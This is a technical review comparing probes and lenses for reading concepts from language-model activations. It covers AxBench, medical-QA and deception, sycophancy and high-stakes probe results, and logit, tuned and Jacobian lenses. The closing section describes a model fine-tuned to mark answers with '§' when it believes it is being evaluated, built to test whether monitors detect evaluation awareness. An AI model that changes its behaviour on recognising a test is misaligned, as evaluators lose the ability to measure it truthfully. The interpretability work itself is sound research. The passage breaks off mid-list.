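In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared twelve ways of detecting whether a passage contains a given concept. They used 500 concepts and two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each concept had 144 training passages, half of them positive, and about 72 test passages. Unlike the training set, the test set also contained hard negatives, which use a related word in another sense. For the concept of riverbanks, a hard negative could be a passage about a savings bank.

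| Method | Basis of the score | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | Difference between class averages | 0.942 |
| Logistic-regression probe | Direction fitted to labelled tokens | 0.940 |
| ReFT-r1 | Direction trained for detection and steering together | 0.938 |
| Prompting | Another language model's rating of the passage | 0.929 |
| Sparse autoencoder, with labels | The feature that best separates the training passages | 0.917 |
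| Bag of words | Logistic regression on word counts | 0.914 |
| Supervised steering vector | Direction trained to make the model write the positive passages | 0.912 |
| Linear artificial tomography | Main direction of the differences between random pairs | 0.712 |
| Sparse autoencoder, without labels | The feature whose description names the concept | 0.695 |
| Principal component analysis | Direction of greatest variance among the positives | 0.652 |
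| Integrated gradients | Sensitivity of a classifier to each token | 0.426 |
| Input × gradient | A simpler version of the same | 0.246 |

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns, without labels, to break activations into many features. The top three methods did not differ significantly. Difference-in-means and logistic regression tied overall, but their results varied somewhat by layer. In Gemma-2-9B, difference-in-means scored 0.955 to logistic regression's 0.933 at layer 20, but 0.921 to 0.942 at layer 31.

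Wu and colleagues also added 3,600 negative passages, so about 1% of cases were positive. They then measured F1, which combines the share of positives caught with the share of flagged passages that are positive. Difference-in-means beat the logistic-regression probe at all four layers, by 0.02 to 0.10. Two readouts with the same AUROC on balanced data can therefore differ noticeably in F1 when positives are rare.

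Word counts score 0.914, so most of this task can be done without the activations. A readout could also score well by detecting the writer's style, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive passages and Gemma wrote the ordinary negatives. Only the hard negatives remove this cue, because GPT-4o-mini wrote them too. On a task like this, one good method can't score much higher than another.

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts in Medical QA*, controlled the difference between training and test text more closely. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and paired each with its correct answer and one wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then produced 4,000 texts by rewriting every question and answer in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's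 everyday language, a clinical note full of abbreviations, and casual internet English.

The four models under study had between 2 and 8 billion parameters, and the prompt asked them whether the answer was medically correct. Mishra and colleagues fitted the readouts only to the textbook versions of 400 questions. They did this once with activations from the last token of the question and once with activations from the first token of the answer. The AUROCs, averaged over the four models, were:

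| Test wording | Logistic regression, end of question | Difference-in-means, end of question | Logistic regression, start of answer | Difference-in-means, start of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.776 | 0.754 | 0.780 | 0.708 |
| Patient | 0.737 | 0.723 | 0.662 | 0.669 |
| Clinical note | 0.673 | 0.731 | 0.566 | 0.685 |
| Casual | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.598 | 0.653 |
| Mean | 0.721 | 0.724 | 0.652 | 0.679 |

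At the end of the question, the overall means of 0.721 and 0.724 are nearly the same. But logistic regression is slightly ahead in three styles, and difference-in-means is ahead by more in the fourth, clinical notes. In all four models, the AUROC of difference-in-means on clinical notes is above the 95% confidence interval for logistic regression. On textbook wording, it is inside that interval in every model, so the small lead of logistic regression there could be due to chance.

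In the two columns for the end of the question, the test sets differ by row. The textbook row uses the 100 held-out questions. The other three rows use all 500, and 400 of those were in the training set in their textbook form. On held-out questions alone, the advantage of difference-in-means on clinical notes rises from about 0.06 to 0.070.

The contrast is sharper at the start of the answer, where logistic regression beats difference-in-means by 0.07 on the wording it was fitted to but does worse on every other wording, by about 0.12 on clinical notes.

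### Where trained probes lead

When training and test examples come from the same dataset, trained probes usually win. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) studied how a model's representation of truth changes when the prompt includes background material. Their statements came from eight datasets, on subjects including political fact checks, film plots and legal bills. As a check on their method, they fitted four kinds of probe to 80% of the examples and tested them on the other 20%, in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters.

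Logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates the classes with the widest possible gap, had the highest accuracy. Difference-in-means did reasonably well, and a small neural network did worse. Adarsh and colleagues plot these accuracies but don't list them, so the size of the lead is uncertain. The result was enough for them because they only needed to know that difference-in-means captures truth fairly well.

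*Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (Yao, Anand and colleagues, 2026) compares trained probes with difference-in-means at distinguishing rhetorical questions from genuine requests for information in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. The probes used the activation at the last token, reduced to 64 dimensions. The RQ dataset has 3,200 training and 1,000 test questions from Twitter, and the SRAQ dataset has 384 training and 484 test questions from Reddit. On RQ, the trained probes reached an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.9 across much of the network, compared with about 0.8 for difference-in-means in the deeper layers. On SRAQ, the trained probes reached 0.8 to 0.85, only slightly higher than difference-in-means.

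Trained probes can also keep their lead when the data change. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, tested both readouts on three behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

- For deception, the training pairs consist of the same unfinished fact after a prompt that calls the assistant either honest or deceptive. One test set, AI Liar, has 54 examples and also repeats the same answer in two contexts. In the other, Roleplaying, with 742 examples, the honest and deceptive answers differ.
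- For high-stakes situations, the training set has 3,000 artificial single messages, and the new test set has 2,984 real conversations.
- Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false claim. The training set has 2,736 short replies on subjects such as cities and translations, and the new test set has 1,000 replies about arithmetic.

They scored each example in two ways, by averaging over all the relevant tokens or by using only the last one.

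| Test set | Difference-in-means, average | Logistic regression, average | Difference-in-means, last token | Logistic regression, last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, same source as training | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.948 | 0.996 |
| Deception, AI Liar | 0.992 | 0.974 | 0.959 | 0.818 |
| Deception, Roleplaying | 0.654 | 0.706 | 0.669 | 0.554 |
| High stakes, same source | 0.962 | 0.993 | 0.885 | 0.968 |
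| High stakes, real conversations | 0.737 | 0.774 | 0.687 | 0.686 |
| Sycophancy, same source | 0.928 | 0.970 | 0.976 | 0.975 |
| Sycophancy, arithmetic | 0.802 | 0.825 | 0.879 | 0.847 |

On data from the same source, logistic regression beats or practically ties difference-in-means every time. AUROC understates some of these leads. For high-stakes messages with averaging, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.993 and difference-in-means had 0.962, but at a false-alarm rate of 1% they caught 86% and 40% of the positives, respectively.

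Bajwa and Poesio conclude that logistic regression detects deception and high stakes best on new data, while difference-in-means detects sycophancy best. They compare the best version of each readout. When the readouts use the same token rule, this split by behaviour disappears. With averaging over tokens, logistic regression leads on three of the four new test sets, including the one for sycophancy. With the last token, difference-in-means leads on three and ties on the fourth.

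Only two of these differences on new data have confidence intervals that don't overlap: logistic regression's lead on real high-stakes conversations with averaging, and difference-in-means' lead on Roleplaying with the last token. The first is more convincing because Bajwa and Poesio chose the layer that suited difference-in-means. The medical study has the opposite bias. Mishra and colleagues compared the two readouts at the layer where logistic regression did best on textbook wording, but difference-in-means still did better on clinical notes.

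### The same AUROC for different rankings

Two readouts can have similar AUROCs and still rank different texts highest. Yao and colleagues compared the highest-ranked fifth of texts from difference-in-means with the highest-ranked fifth from a trained probe on their test sets. The number of texts in both fifths, divided by the number in at least one, was about 0.25. In the SRAQ test set, where a fifth is 97 texts, that means about 39 shared texts, compared with about 19 expected by chance. The lowest-ranked fifths overlapped more, at about 0.5, or about 65 shared texts.

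Two probes can have the same AUROC but different texts at the top of their rankings, because AUROC only compares positives with negatives and ignores the order among the positives. Suppose two probes both rank every rhetorical question above every genuine one, which gives each an AUROC of 1, but order the rhetorical questions independently of each other. About 63% of the questions in SRAQ are rhetorical. If the test set has the same proportion, the probes' top 97 lists would share only about 31 texts.

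Yao and colleagues interpret the low overlap as a sign that the probes capture different aspects of rhetoric. The directions also differ. The cosine similarity between difference-in-means and the trained probes was mostly below 0.7 on RQ and about 0.5 on SRAQ. Sampling noise could explain part of this, because directions estimated from a few hundred examples can be quite unstable. Logistic regression and a support vector machine agreed almost perfectly, but that doesn't rule out noise, because both were fitted to the same examples and would share the same errors.

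Changing the training data had at least as large an effect as changing the method. A direction fitted to one dataset had an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.8 on the other, but the fifth of texts it ranked highest there often had an overlap below 0.2 with the top fifth from a direction fitted to that dataset. Yao and colleagues then ranked the SRAQ texts by two difference-in-means directions, one fitted to Twitter data and one to Reddit data. The text ranked first by the Twitter direction was ranked 230th by the Reddit direction. The Reddit direction gave high scores to long arguments that use questions to introduce each step, while the Twitter direction gave them to short outbursts such as "Wait, what?" Anyone who interprets directions by reading their highest-scoring texts could therefore reach quite different conclusions from two directions that both classify well.

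### What could explain the difference

**A shift between training and test data** is the explanation with the best direct evidence. When Mishra and colleagues changed the wording but kept the medical facts, the models and the fitted readouts the same, difference-in-means overtook logistic regression. They also fitted logistic regression to an equal mix of all four styles, which raised its AUROC on clinical notes by about 0.08 on average. Switching to difference-in-means gave a similar gain of 0.07, so logistic regression seems to have done worse on clinical notes largely because its training set contained none.

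Distribution shift doesn't always favour difference-in-means. In Bajwa and Poesio's results with averaging, logistic regression led by 0.03 on artificial high-stakes messages and by 0.04 on real conversations. On deception, the two methods tied before the shift, and logistic regression led by 0.05 on Roleplaying. In the medical study, Mishra and colleagues tested only logistic regression on the largest shift, from MedQA to MedMCQA, a set of Indian entrance-exam questions. Its AUROC fell by 0.21, but there is no difference-in-means result to compare it with.

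The theory predicts that a shift in the data should hurt a readout that relies on correlations with unrelated features in its training data. Two results support this indirectly. In Mallen and Belrose's experiment, whitened difference-in-means did about as badly as logistic regression, although the two are fitted differently. *How well do truth probes generalise?* found that whitening improved results on familiar data and worsened them on new data. Both results suggest that the problem comes from relying on correlations rather than from cross-entropy. This is still an inference, because a direct test would have to identify the unrelated features and vary them separately.

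Mishra and colleagues suggest that the penalty in logistic regression ties the probe too closely to textbook wording, and that difference-in-means avoids this because it has no penalty. They did not test this by varying the penalty. In theory, a heavier penalty should instead help on clinical notes, because it generally brings logistic regression closer to the mean difference.

Badly chosen penalties may well account for some of the wins of difference-in-means. Mallen and Belrose, Mishra and colleagues, and Bajwa and Poesio all used a preset penalty. Wu and colleagues tuned each method separately and found a tie, while Yao and colleagues selected their trained probes on validation data and found that they did better than difference-in-means. But if the validation examples resemble the training examples, tuning favors a penalty that makes full use of the training correlations, and that penalty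 may be wrong for new data. None of these comparisons shows how much of the gap would remain with the best penalty for the test data.

With few examples, logistic regression should be worse at learning which correlations are real. The rhetorical-question results fit this, since trained probes led clearly with 3,200 training examples and barely with 384. But the two datasets also differ in source, text length and labelling method. The pattern doesn't hold across studies. Mallen and Belrose had 4,096 examples, more than any of the other studies used for a single probe, and difference-in-means won by 0.07. Sample size may matter more for results on familiar data, where logistic regression benefits from learning the correlations accurately, than on new data.

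If every positive example has a matching negative, the difference in means equals the average difference within pairs, so anything the two examples in a pair share cancels out. This could explain why difference-in-means did well on AI Liar, where the honest and deceptive versions contain the same answer, and less well on Roleplaying, where they don't. But AI Liar has only 54 examples, so this is a guess. Pairing doesn't seem to be necessary for difference-in-means to do well, since it also did well on AxBench, where the positive and negative passages responded to different instructions.

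One partial test is to give logistic regression the same information. *How well do truth probes generalise?* tested a version of logistic regression that subtracted the average activation of all the answers to a question before fitting. This made little difference to how well it generalised. Mallen and Belrose fitted another version to the activations of a statement marked true and the same statement marked false. It scored 0.75, compared with 0.74 for ordinary logistic regression, although it also used a different token.

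How difference-in-means compares with a trained probe can depend on the model. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fitted four kinds of probe to affirmative statements and tested them on the negated versions, using eight Llama models from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The differences between probes became negligible from Llama-2-13B-Chat onwards, and Bao and colleagues conclude that in capable models the model matters more than the probe. Bajwa and Poesio report that Marks and Tegmark found something similar, with difference-in-means classifying worse than logistic regression in Llama-2-7B and about as well in the 13B and 70B versions.

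Difference-in-means doesn't always match a trained probe. The medical study found near-equal averages for the two methods in models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, but Yao and colleagues found a clear gap in a model with 70 billion. Difference-in-means may work well for truth in simple statements because a capable model separates true from false so well that any reasonable direction works. It can fail on other tasks. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, a study of conflicting instructions, it scored lowest.

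In Bajwa and Poesio's results on Roleplaying and arithmetic, the choice of token changed whether logistic regression or difference-in-means scored higher, with the same model, layer and examples. They attribute the last token's strength on sycophancy to the data, where replies follow a template and differ only near the end. That explains why both readouts improve on arithmetic when they use the last token, but not why difference-in-means improves more. On Roleplaying, logistic regression falls from 0.706 with averaged tokens to 0.554 with the last token, while difference-in-means barely changes. One possible reason is that averaging removes some of the noise that logistic regression would otherwise fit, but Bajwa and Poesio did not test this.

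## How lenses turn activations into words

A lens passes an activation from the middle of the model through the model's own output step, and the highest-scoring tokens form a list of words a person can read. Unlike a probe, it needs no labelled examples of the property of interest. The three main lenses differ in how they make up for the layers they skip.

### The output step

Researchers usually call the output matrix, which has one row per vocabulary token, the unembedding matrix and write it as *W*_U. The model normalises the final activation before applying it. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) gives a common form of this normalisation, and the whole output step is then

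$$p=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_L)\big),\qquad \mathrm{norm}(h)=\frac{\Gamma h}{r(h)}$$

Here *h*_L is the final activation, *r(h)* is the root mean square of the entries of *h*, and Γ multiplies each entry by a learned factor. The softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, without changing their ranking.

All three lenses apply this step to an activation from an earlier layer ℓ, after a correction that consists of a matrix *M* and a constant vector *b*:

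$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(M_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell)\big)$$

| Lens | Matrix *M* | Constant *b* | What the fit requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens (2020) | Identity | Zero | Nothing |
| Tuned lens (2023) | Learned | Learned | Text, and the model's final output on it |
| J-lens (2026) | Average Jacobian | Zero | Text, and the model's internal sensitivities on it |

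### The logit lens

The final activation is *h*_ℓ plus everything the later layers add to the residual stream. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes the logit lens as setting those additions to zero. Doing so assumes that a concept in the middle of the model already lies along the direction it will have at the output. This is often roughly true in the last layers, where little is left to add, but a transformer's design doesn't guarantee it in earlier layers.

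The lens works reasonably well on GPT-2, but Belrose and colleagues found that it fails on several other models. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top word was often the input token in more than half of the layers.

The logit lens can also favour certain words whatever the text is about. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues averaged the probability of each vocabulary token over a large sample of text, once for the lens and once for the model's final output. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By comparison, the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by 0.0068 bits. A word may therefore appear at the top of a logit-lens list for almost any input. Comparing one word's score across prompts is safer than comparing different words within one list.

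### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens to correct both problems. The constant *b* stands in for what the later layers add on average, and the matrix *M* translates between the coordinates of the two layers. They learn both by minimising the difference between the lens's probabilities *q* and the model's final probabilities *p*, averaged over text:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{v} p_v\log\frac{p_v}{q_v}\right]$$

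The sum runs over all tokens *v* in the vocabulary. Training starts with *M* equal to the identity, so the tuned lens begins as the logit lens. Training then runs for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or 66 million in total. The model doesn't change during training. The trained lens had a much lower bias than the logit lens.

The tuned lens is trained to match the model's own output rather than a human label, so its training doesn't teach it facts that the model lacks. But training on the model's output can also hide intermediate steps. Given the prompt "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is", a model might first compute "Mars" and then "red". The tuned lens is trained to predict "red" at every layer, never "Mars". Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, report that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead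 to the answer on prompts like this. They found it less useful than the logit lens for inspecting a model's internal computation.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in July 2026, starts from cause and effect. If someone changes an activation slightly, the final activations at that position and at later positions change too. The Jacobian is the table of these sensitivities: the number in row *i* and column *j* is the rate at which entry *i* of the final activation changes as entry *j* of the earlier one changes. The lens uses the average of many such tables:

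$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

where *t* is the position of the activation and *t′* is the same or a later position. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over a thousand prompts that resemble the text used to train language models. A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes a concept's general tendency to make the model say a word with the particular use of the concept in that prompt. Averaging is meant to keep only the general tendency. The top words are therefore those that the activation would, on average across contexts, push the model towards saying, now or later.

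The fit takes three steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt and record its activations.
2. For each entry of the final activation, work backwards through the model to find how sensitive it is to every earlier activation.
3. Average the sensitivities over positions and prompts, separately for each layer.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) say in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that building a lens takes one forward pass and one backward pass per activation entry for each prompt. With 4,096 entries and a thousand prompts, this is about 4 million backward passes, which can run in batches. This is done only once per model, and reading an activation afterwards takes a single matrix multiplication.

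According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, the published code adds up the effects on later positions, whereas the formula averages them. For prompts of equal length, this gives the average over all pairs of positions times a constant, which the normalisation then removes. The code also skips the first 16 positions of each prompt, where activations have unusual statistics.

In one example, Gurnee and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. None of the arithmetic appeared in the output. They applied the J-lens to the activations in the middle of the word "crookedly". It gave "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers, then "nine", and then "seven". In the last few layers it gave "edly", the next piece of text to be copied.

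### A rotation in two dimensions

Setting *J* to the identity matrix in the J-lens formula gives the logit lens. The two lenses agree exactly at the last layer, because no layers remain after it, but they can give different words at earlier layers.

Suppose that an activation has two entries and the vocabulary has two words. The row of the unembedding matrix for "cat" is (1, 0) and the row for "dog" is (0, 1). The activation is (1, 0), and the remaining layers rotate every activation anticlockwise by 90 degrees. Leaving out normalisation, the Jacobian is the rotation matrix in every context, so the average is too:

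$$J=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad J\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

The logit lens takes the inner products of (1, 0) with the two rows, which gives "cat" a score of 1 and "dog" a score of 0. The J-lens first rotates the activation to (0, 1), so "cat" gets 0 and "dog" gets 1. The model also outputs "dog", because the later layers add (−1, 1) to the activation, which the logit lens leaves out. A tuned lens trained on varied activations would learn the same rotation and also give "dog" the higher score.

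If the rotation were only 30 degrees, the final activation would be (0.87, 0.5), and both lenses would output "cat". The logit lens can still produce the right word after a moderate change of coordinates, which helps explain why it works close to the output.

### When the average Jacobian is the best linear readout

In the rotation example, one matrix describes the later layers perfectly. Real layers are not linear, so the Jacobian changes from one activation to the next, and it isn't obvious what the average represents. In August 2026, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, compared it with the best linear prediction of the model's later activity. Let *y* = *f(h)* be the final activation averaged over the present and later positions. The linear rule that predicts *y* from *h* with the smallest squared error has the slope

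$$W^*=\mathrm{Cov}(y,h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

If *y* were a yes-or-no label, this would be the direction of whitened difference-in-means. Yan and colleagues show that the average Jacobian equals *W*\* under these conditions:

- The activations follow a Gaussian distribution.
- Their covariance has an inverse.
- The function *f* is smooth and doesn't grow too fast.

The proof uses integration by parts to turn the average slope of *f* into an average of *f* weighted by how steeply the log-density of the activations falls. For a Gaussian, that steepness is linear in *h*, so the weighted average equals the covariance formula above.

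An example with a single number shows why the distribution matters. The function *f(h)* = *h*³ has slope 3*h*². If *h* follows a standard bell curve, the average slope and the best-fitting slope are both 3. If instead 90% of the values come from a bell curve with variance 0.5 and the rest from one with variance 5.5, the overall variance is still 1 and the average slope is still 3, but the best-fitting slope is 9.75 because rare large values dominate the squared error.

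Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object to the analysis because transformer activations are known to have heavy tails, with a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues had allowed for a gap and derived a formula for it. The gap requires both non-Gaussian activations and curvature in *f*. If *f* is linear, the formula gives zero whatever the distribution. Curvature also causes a separate error, since even the best linear fit can't follow a curve. In Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that both errors shrink towards the last layer, and they use this to explain why the J-lens does badly in early layers.

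The theorem also assumes that the model's later activity is a function of the one activation being read, but in a transformer it also depends on activations at other positions. Suppose *y* = *h* + *c*, where *c* comes from another position, both *h* and *c* have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. The Jacobian with respect to *h* is 1, but the best-fitting slope is 1.5, because *h* also helps to predict *c*. The Jacobian and the slope differ even though everything is Gaussian and linear. A lens trained to match the output, such as the tuned lens, will include the extra 0.5. This is one way it could show an answer that the activation itself does not cause.

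Even where the theorem holds, it covers only the slope of the best linear prediction. That prediction also has a constant term, which the J-lens leaves out. Apart from normalisation, this omission shifts a token's score by the same amount for every activation at that layer. It can change which words rank highest, but it doesn't change how prompts rank on a single word, so that word's AUROC is unaffected.

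### What averaging favours

Ostrow and colleagues describe the J-lens without assuming Gaussian activations. They measure how strongly the average Jacobian responds to a direction *v* of length 1, and split the response into three factors:

$$\lVert Jv\rVert = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

The factor *a* is the average size of the direction's effect on the final activations. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1. The lag coherence ρ_τ is high when the effect stays the same from one later position to the next, and the context coherence ρ_c is high when it stays the same from one context to another.

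To illustrate context coherence with the rotation example, suppose the later layers rotate activations anticlockwise in three quarters of contexts and clockwise in the rest. The average effect of (1, 0) is 0.75 × (0, 1) + 0.25 × (0, −1) = (0, 0.5). This is half as long as the effect in any single context, so the context coherence is 0.5. If the two rotations were equally common, the average would be zero and the lens would show nothing, although the activation has a strong effect in every context. A labelled probe could still read the activation, because a probe doesn't depend on what later layers do with it.

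The theory predicts that the J-lens will favour steady information, such as the topic of a document, over information that changes from word to word, such as grammar. Ostrow and colleagues tested this prediction on small two-layer transformers trained to track three hidden variables, varying how long each persisted, how fast it rotated, and how much its meaning depended on context. The lens ranked the variables in the predicted order in nearly every run, but no one has yet run such a test on a full-sized language model.

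The directions that the lens picks out may account for little of the activation's variance. Gurnee and colleagues approximated activations as positively weighted combinations of a few word directions from the J-lens, usually no more than 25, and these combinations never explained more than 10% of the variance. Ostrow and colleagues prove that the directions selected by averaging can explain an arbitrarily small or large share of the variance, so a small share doesn't make them unimportant. It does mean that a probe can use a lot of information in the activation that a short list of words leaves out.

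### Variants of the J-lens

Most variants keep the J-lens formula and change how they estimate the matrix. Yan and colleagues average only the largest Jacobians and treat the rest as noise, after finding that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the Jacobians' total squared size. In most of these pairs, an activation affects the output at its own position. The others involve a few positions that influence, or are influenced by, many others. Keeping the top 20% of Jacobians raised the number of places where the lens listed a known intermediate concept among its top ten words from 18.7 to 22.1 per prompt, averaged over six tasks, but keeping only the top 1% lowered it to 16.5.

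The J++-lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey developed, sorts positions into groups. As Petrowitsch and colleagues describe it, an algorithm divides each layer's activations into eight clusters of similar ones and averages the Jacobians within each. The lens is a weighted sum of the eight results:

$$J^{++}_\ell=\sum_{i=1}^{8}w_{\ell,i}\,J_{\ell,i}$$

Ayonrinde and Lindsey choose each cluster's weight so that the J++-lens reads out the intermediate step on tasks where they know that step. For example, when a prompt asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, the lens should show "heart". Clusters with incoherent readouts get small or negative weights. Weighting each cluster by its share of positions would give the ordinary J-lens. Unlike the J-lens, the J++-lens depends on labelled tasks, but the labels don't have to concern the property that someone later wants to detect.

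*R-Lens* changes how each Jacobian is calculated. Sensitivities pass backwards through every layer, and errors can build up on the way. The R-lens holds some quantities constant during this backward pass, such as the divisor in each normalisation step. Where two signals multiply each other, it gives each half the credit. The J++-lens uses a similar backward pass.

Ostrow and colleagues also propose a family of lenses for detecting faster changes. The ordinary J-lens gives the effects on all later positions the same sign. The ω-J-lens multiplies them by a wave of frequency ω, so at the highest frequency the signs alternate from one position to the next. In the small transformers, each frequency revealed the hidden variables that changed at a matching speed. These lenses might make grammar easier to read in a language model.

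For models that process both images and text, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, give image, text and formatting tokens equal total weight in the average, because an image can produce far more tokens than the question about it. They also found that the same uninformative words ranked highest for many different images, so they subtract the average activation over a set of ordinary photographs from the activation being read before applying the lens.

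### From a word list to a yes-or-no score

A list of words doesn't have an AUROC. To use a lens as a classifier, someone has to turn the list into one number. The usual way is to choose a group *A* of words that indicate the property and a control group *B* of unrelated words, and compare their probabilities. One version adds up the log-probabilities in each group, divides by the number of words so that a larger group doesn't count for more, and subtracts:

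$$S(h)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{v\in A}\log p_v(h)-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{v\in B}\log p_v(h)$$

The control group is needed because probabilities must add up to 1. If the lens puts 90% on a comma, only 10% is left for all other words, including the words in *A*. The subtraction cancels this effect.

It also makes the score very similar to a probe's. The softmax's denominator cancels, and for the J-lens with the normalisation above, what remains is

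$$S(h)=\frac{1}{r(J_\ell h)}\;\big(J_\ell^\top\Gamma(\bar u_A-\bar u_B)\big)\cdot h$$

where ū is the average of the unembedding rows in each group. Apart from the positive factor in front, this is an inner product with a direction, just as in difference-in-means. The direction comes from a choice of words and the model's own weights instead of from labelled activations. The factor in front never changes the sign of the score, but it can change the order of two prompts.

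Another version adds the probabilities in each group before taking the logarithm. The choice between the two versions can reverse a ranking. In an invented example, group *A* is "test" and "evaluation", and group *B* is "table" and "river".

| | "test" | "evaluation" | "table" | "river" | Average the logs | Log of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4% | 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0 | 2.31 |
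| Prompt 2 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.10 | 1.10 |

Averaging the log probabilities ranks Prompt 2 higher, because the very low probability of "evaluation" pulls down Prompt 1's average. Taking the log of the total probability ranks Prompt 1 higher, because one likely word is enough to make the total high. The log of the total suits a group of synonyms, which are unlikely to all have high probability at once, but it is no longer an inner product with a fixed direction.

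Donnelly and colleagues used total probabilities in their study of models that recognise evaluations. They took a group of evaluation words from Gurnee and colleagues, recreated the matching control group, and measured how well the probabilities separated the two kinds of response. They read the activations at 11 points in the input, the reasoning and the output. They chose the layers from Gurnee and colleagues' earlier findings, without using their own labels.

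*U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, uses the direction of a single word as its score. It reads every model at a depth chosen in advance, two-thirds of the way through the layers (for example, layer 40 of 60).

Unlike a labelled probe, a lens score needs no fitting set. It therefore has no penalty to tune and no class averages or covariance to estimate from a few hundred examples, and it can't reflect accidental differences between the positive and negative examples in such a set. However, the researcher has to choose the words, the control group, the rule for combining them and the layers. The researcher also still needs labelled cases to set a threshold and measure performance.

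The form of a word also matters. In the tokeniser that Huang and Wang used, "bicycle" is a single token only when a space comes before it; otherwise it splits into "b" and "icycle". A lens may also give the right concept in another language. In one example in *R-Lens*, a Chinese expression for "of color" came up after the English word "color", and a group of English words would have missed it. Someone who tries many word groups and keeps the one with the best test score is fitting to the test labels by hand, so the result is no longer comparable with that of a probe tested on unseen data.

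### What a lens can miss

Many concepts have no token of their own. "Prompt injection" takes at least two, and "injection" alone could refer to a vaccine. A group of related words is only a partial substitute, because each word brings in its other meanings. Gurnee and colleagues list this among the main limitations of the J-lens, and *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* is an attempt to overcome it. A probe doesn't have this problem, since its labels can stand for anything a person can sort examples by.

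Gurnee and colleagues found J-lens readouts noisy and largely uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model. These layers might not yet hold anything the model could put into words, or the lens might fail to read what they hold. *R-Lens* provides evidence that the lens is at least part of the problem. After "The athlete Michael Jordan", the R-lens listed "basketball" at layer 4, while the J-lens didn't list it until layer 20. The R-lens found known intermediate concepts more often than the J-lens in all but the smallest models tested, where it had no advantage. If a word is missing from an early-layer J-lens list, that is therefore weak evidence that the model hasn't represented the concept.

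The J-lens can also fail throughout a model. In *J Lens*, an attempt to replicate the method on GPT-2, it did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each prompt when fitting, a choice the formula doesn't mention, improved the typical rank of the target word in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, but the logit lens was still roughly a hundred times better. GPT-2 is a small model from 2019, so these results may not carry over to larger ones.

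The first-order approximation is the hardest limit to remove. A Jacobian describes the effect of a small change, but the lens applies it to the whole activation. Suppose later layers respond to the size of an entry and ignore its sign, so that 2 and −2 both make the model output "loud". The slope is positive on one side of zero and negative on the other. If both signs are equally common, the average slope is zero, and fitting the lens on more text would not make it show "loud".

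## Lenses and probes tested on the same activations

Donnelly and colleagues tested how well ten probes, 22 J-lens readouts and 18 activation-oracle readouts predict whether their trained model prints the sign §, which it does when it classifies a prompt as a test. None predicted this reliably, and which one performs best depends on how one combines the results from different benchmarks.

### What the sign records

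Donnelly and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents about a company whose "X100" models add § to an answer whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. A second round of training removed mentions of tests and of the § sign from the model's reasoning. In the main experiments, the system prompt identifies the model as part of the X100 series.

This instruction strongly affects how often the sign appears. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it appeared in 5% of answers. That rose to 94% when the researchers added a sentence about an ongoing capability evaluation, and fell to zero when they instead added that no evaluation was taking place.

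However, the § sign mostly tracks recognition that the question looks like a test item. Another language model labelled the original Qwen model's reasoning on the same prompts for remarks of this kind and for remarks that the user intends to test the model. The trained model printed the sign 72.4% of the time when the original reasoning contained a remark about a test-like question, and 16.5% of the time when it didn't. For remarks about the user's intention, the figures were 10.6% with the remark and 23.7% without it. A readout that perfectly detected suspicion of the user's motives would therefore do badly against this label.

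AUROC needs both positive and negative cases, which rules out benchmarks such as MMLU, where the sign appeared in 99.7% of answers. The main results cover four benchmarks:

- WildChat contains real conversations with a chatbot (§ in 14.8% of answers).
- BBH contains reasoning problems (63.2%).
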